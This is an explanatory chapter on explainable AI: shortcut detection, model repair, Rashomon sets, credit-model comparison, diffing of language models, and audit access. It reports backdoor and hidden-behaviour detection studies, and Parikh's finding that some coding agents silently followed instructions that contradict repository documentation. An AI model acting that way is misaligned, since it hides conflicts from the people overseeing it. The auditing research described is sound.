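Once developers suspect that a model relies on a copyright tag, they hardly need an explanation to check. They can paste the tag onto 100 pictures, paste a plain patch of the same size onto copies of those pictures, and count how many predictions change in each case.

People who don't already suspect a particular fault have to notice something odd in the explanations. They may not, because the images they inspect may lack the tag, or may contain it and still all be classified correctly. A heat map also shows only a location, as in Rudin's example of the husky and the flute. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, point out that attributions can miss a model's sensitivity to colour, scale and position, and cannot highlight something that is absent.

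Naturally occurring shortcuts are also harder to detect automatically than deliberate sabotage. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplanes in one set of training images. In another set, they put it on 10% of all images and labelled these "aeroplane", a typical backdoor attack. A method that looks for outliers in a network's activations detected the backdoor images perfectly (AUC 1.0), but for the patched aeroplanes it did barely better than guessing (AUC just above 0.5). Patched aeroplanes are harder to detect because their activations still resemble those of other aeroplanes, whereas a cat labelled "aeroplane" is an obvious outlier.

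### Repairing the model

The simplest way to remove a shortcut is to delete the affected images and retrain, but this would have cost the horse dataset about a fifth of its horses. Anders and colleagues proposed two alternatives. One adds the tag to images of other classes and continues training, so that the tag no longer predicts "horse". The other leaves the trained weights alone and inserts an extra step at one layer of the network:

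*h*(*x*) = *x* − *v* (*v*ᵀ*x* − *v*ᵀ*z*).

Here *x* is the list of activations, *v* is a direction of length 1 that represents the tag, and *z* is the average of *x* over clean images. If an image has a value of 5 in the tag's direction and clean images average 1, the step changes the 5 to 1 and leaves all other directions unchanged. This takes little compute, but it also removes any useful information the network stores in the same direction. The researchers report that both methods significantly reduced the models' reliance on shortcuts.

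Average accuracy can make a successful repair look harmful. Suppose a validation set has 500 horses, 490 of them with a tag, and 500 other pictures, 10 of them with a tag. A model that looks only at the tag has an accuracy of 98%, but it is wrong about every untagged horse and every tagged picture of something else. A repaired model that is right about 90% of each group raises accuracy on those two groups from 0% to 90%, but lowers average accuracy by 8 points, to 90%. Because the two groups have only ten pictures each, one picture changes a group's accuracy by 10 points, so choosing between two repairs is largely guesswork.

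Many repair methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting, for example, uses them to assemble a small balanced dataset and retrains only the network's last layer on it. Bender and colleagues avoid the need for such labels with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). A generative model alters an image until the classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher judges whether the relevant feature has changed. If a hair-colour classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women, the generative model may turn a blond woman into a blond man. The teacher rejects the new prediction, "not blond", and the altered image is added to the training data with the label "blond". Developers then retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

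In the reported experiments, CFKD beat the alternatives on five datasets, including one in which a copyright tag was correlated with smiling. The teacher can be a person, but the larger experiments also used a model with access to privileged information, such as data without the spurious correlation. A company with such data could train on it directly, so the results with a human teacher matter more in practice.

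*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared CFKD with four other methods, using little data and very strong spurious correlations in both the training and the validation sets. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. These results support using explanations for repair, but they are not independent confirmation, because Delzer and Bender both worked on the 2025 CFKD paper.

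Their less favourable findings are more convincing for the same reason. Most of the methods need labels for the shortcut, which are rarely available. The researchers tried to obtain them with SpRAy, but this worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. The validation sets also contained too few of these images to choose a method's settings reliably.

People can also repair a model by hand if it bases its predictions on named concepts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked spurious concepts for removal before retraining. The study had only six sessions, too few to establish how reliably people choose the right concepts.

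### Faults that appear after release

A model that was sound at release can fail later because the data change. Two of the developers Nguyen and colleagues interviewed named such shifts as a problem. A bank can monitor the model's inputs, its errors or its explanations, and each kind of monitoring detects different changes.

For a fixed model and a fixed comparison dataset, an attribution depends only on the input. If the attributions shift, the inputs must have shifted, so complete monitoring of the inputs would in principle detect the same change. But most teams check one feature at a time. With 200 features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a monthly check produces about ten false alarms. Attributions help teams prioritise the alarms, because a feature that the model ignores keeps an attribution of zero even when its values shift.

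Attributions can also shift when features change only in combination. In the small model *f*(*a*, *b*) = 10 + 4*ab*, suppose all four combinations are equally common at release, but later *b* always equals *a*. Each feature is still +1 half of the time, so checking them separately would miss the change. The partial-dependence profile of *a* would miss it too, because it stays flat at 10. The average Shapley value of *a*, however, rises from 0 to 2. A plot of the average output would show the change with less computation, since that average rises from 10 to 14.

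The comparison dataset has to stay the same. If the bank replaces it with the new data, the Shapley values of *a* and *b* both become 0 for every case, and the bank can no longer use them to see the shift.

Explanations of a model's output cannot reveal a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. In a recession, for example, more borrowers with the same income and debts may default. The inputs, predictions and attributions stay the same, but the errors increase. Monitoring errors is therefore necessary, although a bank may wait years to learn which loans default.

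When outcomes are known, an analyst can attribute the model's loss, rather than its output, to the features and so estimate how much each one helps or harms accuracy. *Explainable AI for Trees* tested this on past hospital data with a model that predicted how long procedures would take. Partway through the data, the researchers swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The average error hardly changed, because the rooms accounted for only a small part of it, but a plot of the loss attributed to one of the rooms changed visibly. The same kind of plot also revealed a previously unknown, temporary fault in the data. Explanations worked better here than ordinary error monitoring, although checking the average error for each room might also have found the swap.

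## How do explanations help to choose between candidate models?

A bank whose loan model has decayed will train several possible replacements, some of which may have almost the same error on the test data. These models can still depend on different features and give different answers to the same applicant. Explanations can show these differences, but deciding which model is better usually takes further evidence.

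### Equally accurate models

Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many different models often have similar error rates. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) attributes the effect to information lost in learning, which leaves gaps that models can fill in different ways.

Even with a single feature, two models with the same error can make different predictions. In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023) construct an example in which *x* is uniform between −1 and 1 and the outcome has the sign of *x* and the size |*x*|^0.366. The best straight line through zero is 1.27*x*. The best tree with one split predicts −0.73 for negative *x* and +0.73 for positive *x*. Both have a mean squared error of 0.041. But at *x* = 0.1, where the true value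 is 0.43, the line predicts 0.13 and the tree predicts 0.73.

A Rashomon set contains all models of a given class whose error is within a small margin of a reference model's error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, write it as

*R*(ε) = { *f* in *F* : E[*L*(*f*)] ≤ E[*L*(*f*ref)] + ε },

where *F* is the class, *L* is the loss, *f*ref is the reference model and ε is the margin. If the reference model refuses or accepts the wrong person in 20% of cases and ε is 1%, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong in at most 21%. *Can we Agree?* (2023) uses the best model as the reference. Fisher and colleagues allow any benchmark, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses.

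They then ask how much the models in this set can differ in their use of one feature. They measure one model's reliance on the feature, *MR*(*f*), by the ratio version of permutation importance, so 1 means that shuffling makes no difference and 2 means that it doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range of these values over the whole set:

*MCR*(ε) = [ min *MR*(*f*), max *MR*(*f*) ], for all *f* in *R*(ε).

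Every good model in the class relies on the feature if the minimum is well above 1, and none relies on it much if the maximum is close to 1.

The range can be wide when two features are identical. Suppose *b* always equals *a*, and the outcome is 10 + 4*a* plus or minus 2 at random. The models 10 + 4*a* and 10 + 4*b* make the same prediction for every row, and both have a mean squared error of 4. Shuffling *a* gives half of the rows the wrong sign and raises the first model's expected error to 36, so its reliance on *a* is 36/4 = 9. The second model ignores *a*, so its reliance on *a* is 1.

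Every model 10 + α*a* + β*b* with α + β = 4 fits equally well, and its reliance on *a* is 1 + α²/2. If ε is 0 and the class allows only weights of zero or more, the model class reliance is [1, 9] for both *a* and *b*. If the class also allows negative weights, the range has no upper limit. For example, the model 10 + 100*a* − 96*b* makes the same predictions, but its reliance on *a* is 5,001. Anyone who reports such a range should therefore name the model class.

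The minimum of 1 for each feature means that the bank can drop either of them, but not both. If the analyst shuffles *a* and *b* together, so that they stay equal in every row, all models in the set have a reliance of 9.

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts new arrests with a secret formula. Using criminal records from Broward County, they trained flexible models to predict the COMPAS score and calculated how much the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion depends on at least one of their accurate models relying on these features as much as COMPAS does, which is hard to check without access to COMPAS. Race and sex could also influence the score without being dominant.

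Finding the exact range requires searching the whole Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear models and a flexible extension of them, but leave the problem open for neural networks. A team can approximate the range by training many models, keeping the accurate ones and recording their lowest and highest reliance. The true range may be wider, because training may never produce the most extreme models.

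### The Rashomon quartet

Biecek and colleagues also built a larger example, the Rashomon quartet. They trained four types of model on simulated data with three features and adjusted the settings until all four had an *R*² of 0.729 and an RMSE of 0.354 on separate test data. Their partial-dependence profiles are nevertheless very different:

| Model | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | rises in a straight line | rises less than a third as steeply | falls slightly |
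| Decision tree | rises, then levels off at both ends | no effect | no effect |
| Random forest | rises | rises about half as much | rises about half as much |
| Neural network | rises | rises about as much | changes direction |

None of the four models has the structure of the true equation, *y* = sin((3*x*₁ + *x*₂)/5) plus noise. This equation does not contain *x*₃, and it gives *x*₁ three times the weight of *x*₂. The linear regression comes close to this ratio, and its small coefficient for *x*₃ is not statistically significant, but the regression does not capture the curve. The decision tree captures the levelling off but ignores *x*₂.

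The models can differ so much because each pair of features has a correlation of 0.9, so one feature can replace another. At each split, the decision tree uses the feature that helps most, which is *x*₁, and it doesn't use the others because it is limited to three levels. The random forest chooses from a random selection of features, so it sometimes has to use *x*₃ instead of *x*₁.

A better score could hardly have settled the choice, because the noise has a standard deviation of ⅓ and even the true equation would have an RMSE of about 0.333, not much below 0.354. Residual plots would help with one of the models, the linear regression, by showing that it needs a curve.

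The disagreement between the models may be less serious in practice than this example suggests. Biecek and colleagues designed the data and controlled the random seeds to produce equal scores, so the quartet shows that such disagreement is possible, but not how common it is. Partial dependence also evaluates the models on unlikely combinations, such as a high *x*₁ with a low *x*₃, where the data barely constrain them. Biecek and colleagues suggest using accumulated local effects for a closer look.

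Explanations may differ much less between models when the features are independent. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* describes five types of model that all learned a simulated credit score from four independent features with low error. For every model, Shapley values ranked credit inquiries first and the length of the credit history second, as in the true formula. For two models, they reversed the order of the last two features, whose true importance is almost equal (25 and 24 points).

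### A current model and its challengers

Banks often compare the model in use (the champion) with possible replacements (the challengers). Bücker and colleagues propose a framework for such comparisons in credit scoring. The team first lists the people involved, the phases in which each deals with the model, and what they need to know. It then chooses explanation methods to meet these needs, starting with performance and moving on to importance and profiles, both for the whole dataset and single customers.

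The researchers demonstrate the framework on data from FICO, a US credit-scoring company, about customers who had requested a credit line of $5,000 to $150,000. The dataset has 10,459 cases and 23 features, and the task is to predict whether a customer was ever more than 90 days overdue within two years. They used 75% of the cases for training and the rest for testing.

The champion is a traditional scorecard with 16 features. An algorithm divided each feature into ranges, and the researchers then corrected some of these by hand. For example, they merged two ranges of the time since the last missed payment because the default rate did not change steadily with that time, as the task required. The challengers included random forests, support vector machines, boosted models (which add up many small decision trees) and two systems that choose a model automatically.

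A logistic regression with splines (smooth curves made of joined pieces) performed best on the test data. The more complex models were only slightly better than the scorecard. These results are a reason to doubt that the bank needs a black box for these data, since the best model is close to a type that people can read.

The comparison doesn't show that splines are the best choice for other banks, or even for this one in later years. With 2,615 test cases, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.01, so chance may explain small differences. The researchers also compared many models on the same test data, which makes the winner's score slightly too good on average. They had no data from a later period, which a bank would normally also use to test a new model.

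**Importance.** The most important feature in a boosted model was an external risk score. Shuffling it raised 1 − AUC from 0.25 to over 0.28. If the champion and a challenger depend mainly on the same features, the bank can expect fewer surprises when it switches models. However, the quartet shows that models with the same most important feature can still use it differently.

The comparison is fair only if the bank measures importance the same way for both models. Bücker and colleagues shuffled features for the challengers but used the range of points for the scorecard. By range of points, the share of instalment loans (33 points) is more important than the external risk score (25 points), although only about 1% of customers get the lowest number of points for their share of instalment loans. Shuffling would give such a small group little weight.

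The researchers then compared the partial-dependence profiles of four models for the external risk score. The profiles of the scorecard, the spline model and a support vector machine were all monotonic, meaning they never changed direction. The boosted model's profile was non-monotonic at the edges, which justifies a closer look at customers with extremely high or low scores. The boosted model may have captured a real pattern that the others missed, or it may have overfitted the few customers in those ranges.

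The other three models' agreement is not strong evidence that the true relationship is monotonic. The splines in the winning model must be straight lines at both ends. A scorecard has only a few wide ranges, and a developer may merge those that break the trend. To find out which model is right, the bank would need outcomes for more customers with extreme scores.

If the response must be monotonic, however, the bank can reject the boosted model without knowing the true relationship. Wherever the average profile moves in the wrong direction, the profiles of at least some individual customers do too. In models with interactions, some individual profiles can move in the wrong direction even where the average does not, because opposite movements can cancel out. A bank that needs a guarantee for every customer therefore has to check the individual profiles or choose a model whose structure ensures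 a monotonic response.

To explain one customer's result with the scorecard, the researchers compared the customer's points for each feature with the average. For the boosted model, they computed break-down attributions with the features in several orders, which also shows how stable the contributions are. A bank could therefore give reasons for a refusal with either model, so the duty to explain decisions does not determine which to choose. The most useful cases to examine are probably those where the champion and the challenger disagree, because only these customers would get a different decision after a switch.

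All the models may also share a mistake. Bücker and colleagues describe a feature that records whether one person or several are liable for a loan. Banks often added a second debtor when the first was not creditworthy enough, so loans with several debtors may have defaulted more often. A model trained on such data would give an applicant a better score if the second debtor withdrew. A challenger trained on the same data would probably learn the same pattern, and comparing the models' profiles would seem to confirm that pattern.

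In the simulated apartment prices from earlier sections, the challenger's unusual profile did point to a real effect. The random forest showed a U-shaped effect of the year of construction, while the linear regression showed almost none. *Summary of Dataset-level Exploration* recommends comparing a flexible model with a rigid one for this reason. Agreement between the models is some reassurance that the relationships are genuine, and where they differ, the flexible model may suggest an improvement to the rigid one.

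The U shape also spans the whole range of years, so it is easier to check than a bend at the edges of the credit data. The developer can add a curved term for the year to the linear regression and see whether the error on new flats falls. If it does, the team may be able to keep the simpler model, and the random forest will have been useful without being deployed.

### Choosing the model with the agreeable explanation

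If several models are equally accurate, a team that chooses the one whose explanation matches what it already believes can make a mistake that the test error does not reveal. In the Rashomon quartet, someone who expected all three features to matter would choose the random forest, although *x*₃ has no effect. Someone who wanted a short list of causes would choose the decision tree and overlook *x*₂.

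A developer can also use the Rashomon set to make a model look fair. Let *a* be a characteristic that the bank may not use, and let *b* be a proxy that always equals it. The developer can replace the model 10 + 4*a* with 10 + 4*b* and truthfully report that the new model does not rely on *a*, even though every applicant gets the same prediction as before. Shuffling the two features together would reveal this, but someone would have to suspect that *b* is a proxy to try it.

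For images, a common test is whether a heat map covers the area that an expert has marked, such as a tumour in an X-ray. Biecek and Samek warn that a mismatch may come from a faulty model instead of a faulty explanation, and that several explanations of a decision may be equally valid. A match doesn't prove that the model is good either, because some heat-map methods outline objects even when part of the network has random weights.

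There is little direct evidence on how well people choose between models by their explanations. The closest test may be *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*. One team trained two similar image classifiers, one on data with a hidden harmful behaviour. Both performed almost equally well on harmless images, and another team had to identify the compromised one. When that team had hints, methods based on adversarial attacks, which look for small changes to an image that alter the prediction, identified the compromised model every time. Integrated gradients and the other techniques had more varied success.

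It is safer to use explanations to raise questions about models than to treat them as a reason to prefer one. Before it sees any profiles, a team can write down its requirements, such as "more missed payments must never lower the predicted risk", and reject the models that violate them. It can then use the differences between the remaining models to design stress tests, which measure performance on inputs that differ from the ordinary test data. If two loan models respond differently to very high incomes, the team can collect loans with such incomes and compare the models' errors on them.

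Breiman suggested averaging the predictions of several good models, which seems to avoid the need to choose one. According to *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), averaging often helps on standard measures and can help on stress tests. But when the models' results on a stress test vary widely, the average can do worse than the best single model. The commentary argues that only thinking harder about how to set up the problem can resolve the Rashomon effect.

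### Comparing language models by their internal features

A company that updates a language model also has to choose between the old and new versions, because the new one may score as well on benchmarks but behave differently in ways nobody thought to test. Researchers call the search for such differences model diffing. It could be easier than explaining a whole model, since fine-tuning usually takes much less computation than the original training and may change the model relatively little.

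A popular tool for this is the crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that covers two models at once. It computes one strength *z*(*j*) for each feature but gives the feature a separate direction in each model:

*x̂*(old) = Σ *z*(*j*) *d*(old, *j*) + a constant

*x̂*(new) = Σ *z*(*j*) *d*(new, *j*) + a constant.

If a feature's direction in the old model has length 0, the feature seems to exist only in the new one. Early crosscoders produced many such features when researchers compared a base model, which only continues text, with the chat model made from it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that most of these features were false positives in Google's Gemma 2 2B base and chat models.

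The cause was a training penalty proportional to each feature's strength times the length of its directions. Suppose a concept contributes *s* to a model's activations, and the crosscoder reconstructs this contribution as *r*. For one input, the crosscoder minimises (*s* − *r*)² + λ*r*, so *r* = *s* − λ/2, or 0 if this is negative. With λ = 1, a contribution of 5 in the new model shrinks to 4.5, but a contribution of 0.3 in the old model shrinks to 0. The concept then appears to be new, although both models have it.

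The other problem is that one shared feature incurs the same penalty as two separate features with the same directions. A crosscoder can therefore represent a single concept as two features, one exclusive to the old model and one exclusive to the new model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

To detect false positives, they calculated the factor by which to multiply a supposedly new feature to best fit the old model's activations, and then the factor that best fits the new model's. If the old model's factor divided by the new model's is near 0, the feature is specific to the new model, and if it is near 1, both models have the feature equally. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text instead of using the penalty. Most of its chat-only features passed the test, including features for questions about the model's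 own experiences, for false statements by the user and for several reasons to refuse a request.

These features also affected the output. The researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. For the first few words of a response, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the less specific half closed 6%. But over full responses, the crosscoder's error term contained at least as much information about the difference between the two models as its features did, so the features are far from a complete account of that difference.

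Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different developers, as a company might when it considers changing suppliers. Their crosscoder reserves some features for each model and shares the rest between them. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square with propaganda, while suppressing it made the answer more truthful. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature for American exceptionalism.

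Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features like these. A feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds is better evidence for the method, because they did not know about this difference beforehand. When they strengthened the feature, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

Most of the features that the method marked as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In a test on artificial data, reserving features revealed more of the true differences but generally also produced more false positives. This is to be expected because the analyst decides in advance how many features to reserve, whatever the real number of differences. Results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and some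 narrower political features in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend the method for a first screening, followed by other tests.

Even a feature that passes these checks may not be a new concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and that current methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. They advise treating features that seem exclusive to one model as hypotheses. A flattery feature found only in the new model would therefore be a reason to test that model for flattery, but not yet a reason to reject it.

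### Comparing language models by their outputs

Customers usually cannot see a commercial model's activations, but they can compare its responses with another model's. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods for doing this. The researchers gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. In the first method, another language model describes how each pair of responses differs, and software groups similar descriptions and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". The second method runs the responses through a separate model and looks for differences in that model's sparse autoencoder features.

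They tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts with two measures. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears more strongly in one of the two responses. Accuracy is the share of those cases in which the hypothesis names the right model. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the language model's descriptions were more abstract. For example, it described a difference as more tables where the autoencoder method described more vertical bars and hyphens.

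In one case, Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both methods found undocumented differences in style, and a direct count confirmed two of them. The share of responses with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. A company whose software cannot display tables would want to know this before switching to the preview.

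Tests with planted differences had mixed results. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, both methods detected that it gave harmful advice. The hypothesis was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). With fewer prompts, the methods could easily have missed it.

Neither method found the planted difference in a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. Both correctly identified that its responses were shorter and less detailed, but this was only a side effect. The assumption never became explicit in the responses to these prompts, so no method that relies on these responses alone could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

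Comparisons of outputs can produce false positives too, because a language model asked to describe differences will usually find some. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) therefore splits the prompts into two parts. A language model proposes a difference after seeing about 20 pairs of responses from one part, and a statistical test on the other part checks whether the difference is real. Without a correction for multiple tests, an analyst who compares two identical versions and tests 100 proposed differences at the 5% level will still find about five that seem real.

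When a team already knows which behaviours matter, it can run the same tests on every version. *Alteron* (2026) does this for text classifiers by comparing a new version with the old one on accuracy and on a set of behavioural rules. One rule might be that changing a person's name must not change the label. The tool can block the release if violations of a rule increase too much. The paper reports tests on retrained, compressed and lower-precision versions of a language classifier, since such updates can change behaviour even if accuracy stays the same.

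In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots and coding agents for a few dollars per model or less. Whether a model kept its position under pressure depended mostly on its generation, while how it did so depended on the company that built it. In another test, Parikh gave coding agents instructions that contradicted the documentation in their repository. Some always complied without mentioning the conflict, and others never did. The same model could also behave differently in different agent software, so a team comparing two versions has to run both in the same software.

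## What do external reviewers do, and what access do they need?

Unlike a bank comparing its own models, which can run any test it likes, external reviewers can test only what they are allowed to see. Their access therefore largely determines which explanations they can produce.

### Who reviews a model?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by who employs them. Internal auditors, such as a bank's validators, work for the organisation. They may see everything, but their employer decides what happens to their findings. Commissioned auditors are outsiders hired by the organisation under a contract that sets the scope of their work. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, creates demand for such auditors because it allows employers to use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year.

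Regulators, journalists and non-profit groups do not work for the organisation they review. A regulator can often demand information and impose penalties. Journalists and non-profit groups choose their own questions and can publish the answers, but they usually have to rely on voluntary cooperation, leaks or freedom-of-information laws.

Other reviewers examine a system after something has gone wrong. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) includes accident investigators, who want to prevent another accident, and courts, which have to determine liability. Insurers may ask for evidence that a system meets the regulations, and sometimes set stricter standards.

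These reviewers ask questions at all three levels of explanation:

| Question | Level | Possible method | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model put a group at a disadvantage? | dataset | compare refusal rates between groups | the model's outputs for a representative dataset, plus true outcomes to compare error rates |
| Why did it refuse this applicant? | instance | search for a counterfactual | the applicant's data and permission to query the model |
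| Has it learned a sound rule? | model | read its structure or study its internal features | the model itself |

An answer at one level may not settle a question at another. In the small model *f*(*a*, *b*) = 10 + 4*ab*, let *a* be an applicant's sex and suppose the bank refuses anyone with an output above 10. It refuses half of the women and half of the men, so comparing refusal rates shows no difference between them. But changing *a* reverses the decision for every applicant. Cen and Alur similarly warn that a statistical test on a whole population may miss an unreasonable decision about one person, and they suggest local or counterfactual methods for such cases.

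McDermid and colleagues add that explanation methods describe what a model does but do not justify it. An attribution can show that a loan model gives great weight to postcodes, but reviewers need documents or interviews with the people who built the model to find out why the bank allowed postcodes in it.

### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what reviewers can do with a system's outputs, its internals and its history.

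With black-box access, reviewers can send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. This is enough to run test sets, try to provoke harmful answers, and produce model-agnostic explanations such as ceteris paribus profiles. The main limitation is that reviewers cannot try every possible input, since a model with only 30 yes-or-no features has over a billion of them. If the loan model approves everyone whose income field is blank, reviewers will discover this only by trying a blank field. They also cannot test parts of the system separately, such as a language model without the filter that screens its answers.

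With white-box access, a reviewer can inspect the model's weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune the model. Gradients make it much easier to search for inputs that cause failures. Fine-tuning can show whether a little extra training brings back a dangerous ability that the developer tried to remove.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the reviewer can collect many cases in which the chatbot does not pander, but it may still do so on the next prompt. With white-box access, the reviewer can train a classifier to tell from the activations whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, this is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt to those views, though not proof, because a better classifier might succeed. Even if the classifier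 succeeds, the chatbot may not use the information in its answers.

Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation, deployment details and results of internal tests. It helps reviewers trace a fault to its cause. For example, queries could show that a credit model gives a better score when a second debtor withdraws, but not the reason, which is that banks used to demand a second debtor from their weaker applicants. Reviewers can also use the internal test results to see what the developer has already checked and look elsewhere.

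Some forms of access fall between black-box and full white-box access. Grey-box access reveals some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words. De facto white-box access, as Casper and colleagues call it, lets reviewers run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights.

### How much access is enough?

Companies have reasons to refuse external reviewers access. Their training methods and weights are trade secrets, a leaked model can help criminals, and training data may contain personal information. Some laws protect these interests. According to Cen and Alur, California's privacy law states that its rules on risk assessments do not require a business to divulge trade secrets.

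Casper and colleagues answer that other industries manage similar risks. Financial auditors, for example, are bound by contract to keep information confidential and must avoid conflicts of interest. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear facilities, and reviewers could similarly work in a secure room at the company. Reviewers could also develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to be run on the real ones. Using mock versions still needs research, because even some indirect information, such as the products of weights and activations, may let someone reconstruct the model.

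Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. Each alternative they consider (the training data, the training procedure, or the model's architecture without its weights) is compatible with many trained models that behave differently, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Only access to the trained model provides direct evidence about the system people will encounter, and black-box access is the form of that access that reveals the least about how the model works. It also lets reviewers test situations that have not yet occurred and use the same test for different types of model.

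Cen and Alur don't claim that it is always sufficient. Around 2017, one formula that Facebook used to rank posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify or drop the weighting.

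The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want more access where the stakes justify more scrutiny, while Cen and Alur worry that audits tailored to every system would be too expensive to repeat on a large scale. Cen and Alur's weakest claim is that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This is true only if the company gives reviewers the same model it gives customers and does not treat reviewers' queries differently. Cen and Alur themselves mention such manipulation as a problem for future research.

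The amount of evidence a reviewer gets may also depend on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. For a limit η on the difference between two groups' refusal rates, they define

*g*(*f*) = |refusal rate of group 1 − refusal rate of group 2| − η,

so the model complies if *g*(*f*) is at most 0. An auditor can presume that it complies and look for evidence against this, or presume that it does not and let the company prove otherwise.

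Suppose a bank refuses 50% of women and 40% of men, and η is 0. With records for 50 women and 50 men, the difference has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is about 2 points and the evidence is strong. If the auditor presumes compliance, the bank does best by handing over as few records as it can. If η is, say, 5 points and the bank has to prove that the difference is smaller, it needs to supply many records. New York's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but do not specify which presumption applies. This is a serious gap, because a test that presumes compliance can never produce statistically significant evidence of compliance.

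### The Rotterdam welfare model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for breaking benefit rules. The city built the model with the consulting firm Accenture. It used 500 decision trees and 315 variables to calculate a risk score between 0 and 1. The variables included age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. In an average year, the city investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores, sometimes by visiting their homes.

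Two outside reviewers examined this model. The city's own court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reported in *gekleurde technologie* (2021) that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices about the model, and that the people selected could not see what part the model had played. It also warned that a variable for low literacy could act as a proxy and lead to biased results.

The second reviewer was Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. Its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes over 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the group contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code. The city also supplied the list of variables, performance evaluations and its data scientists' handbook. It handed over the trained model later, when it faced possible court action.

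The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the chart file accidentally contained the real data, without names or postcodes. After consulting privacy experts and lawyers, the journalists decided to use the data and delete it after publication. They never obtained the labels that recorded who had broken the rules.

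**Methods.** The journalists compared how often members of different groups scored in the top 10%. They then changed one variable at a time, for example by running the model on one copy of the data in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman. This is the calculation behind a partial-dependence profile, except that they counted scores above the threshold as well as averaging them. They repeated the tests on synthetic data and mostly got similar results.

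The two comparisons can give quite different results. Parents were overrepresented among the high scores by a factor of 1.7. When the journalists changed only whether people had a child, the factor was 1.09, so most of the difference came from other variables associated with parenthood. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the sex produced a difference of almost 0.02, because other variables had offset part of the effect.

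Language had a larger effect. Changing all the variables for Dutch proficiency from strong to poor made people about 2.2 times as likely to get a high score. The journalists also changed several characteristics at once, because the model could combine them. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to get a high score as a single Dutch man.

Age was the most important variable in the city's own evaluation, and younger people got higher scores. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, so the model's rule for young people depended on very few cases. A representative sample of the same size would have had about 880 people in that age group.

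According to internal documents, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. If accuracy here means the share of investigations that found a violation, that share would be about 32%, compared with 21% in a random sample. One expert who saw the performance curve called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems a little harsh if that reading is right.

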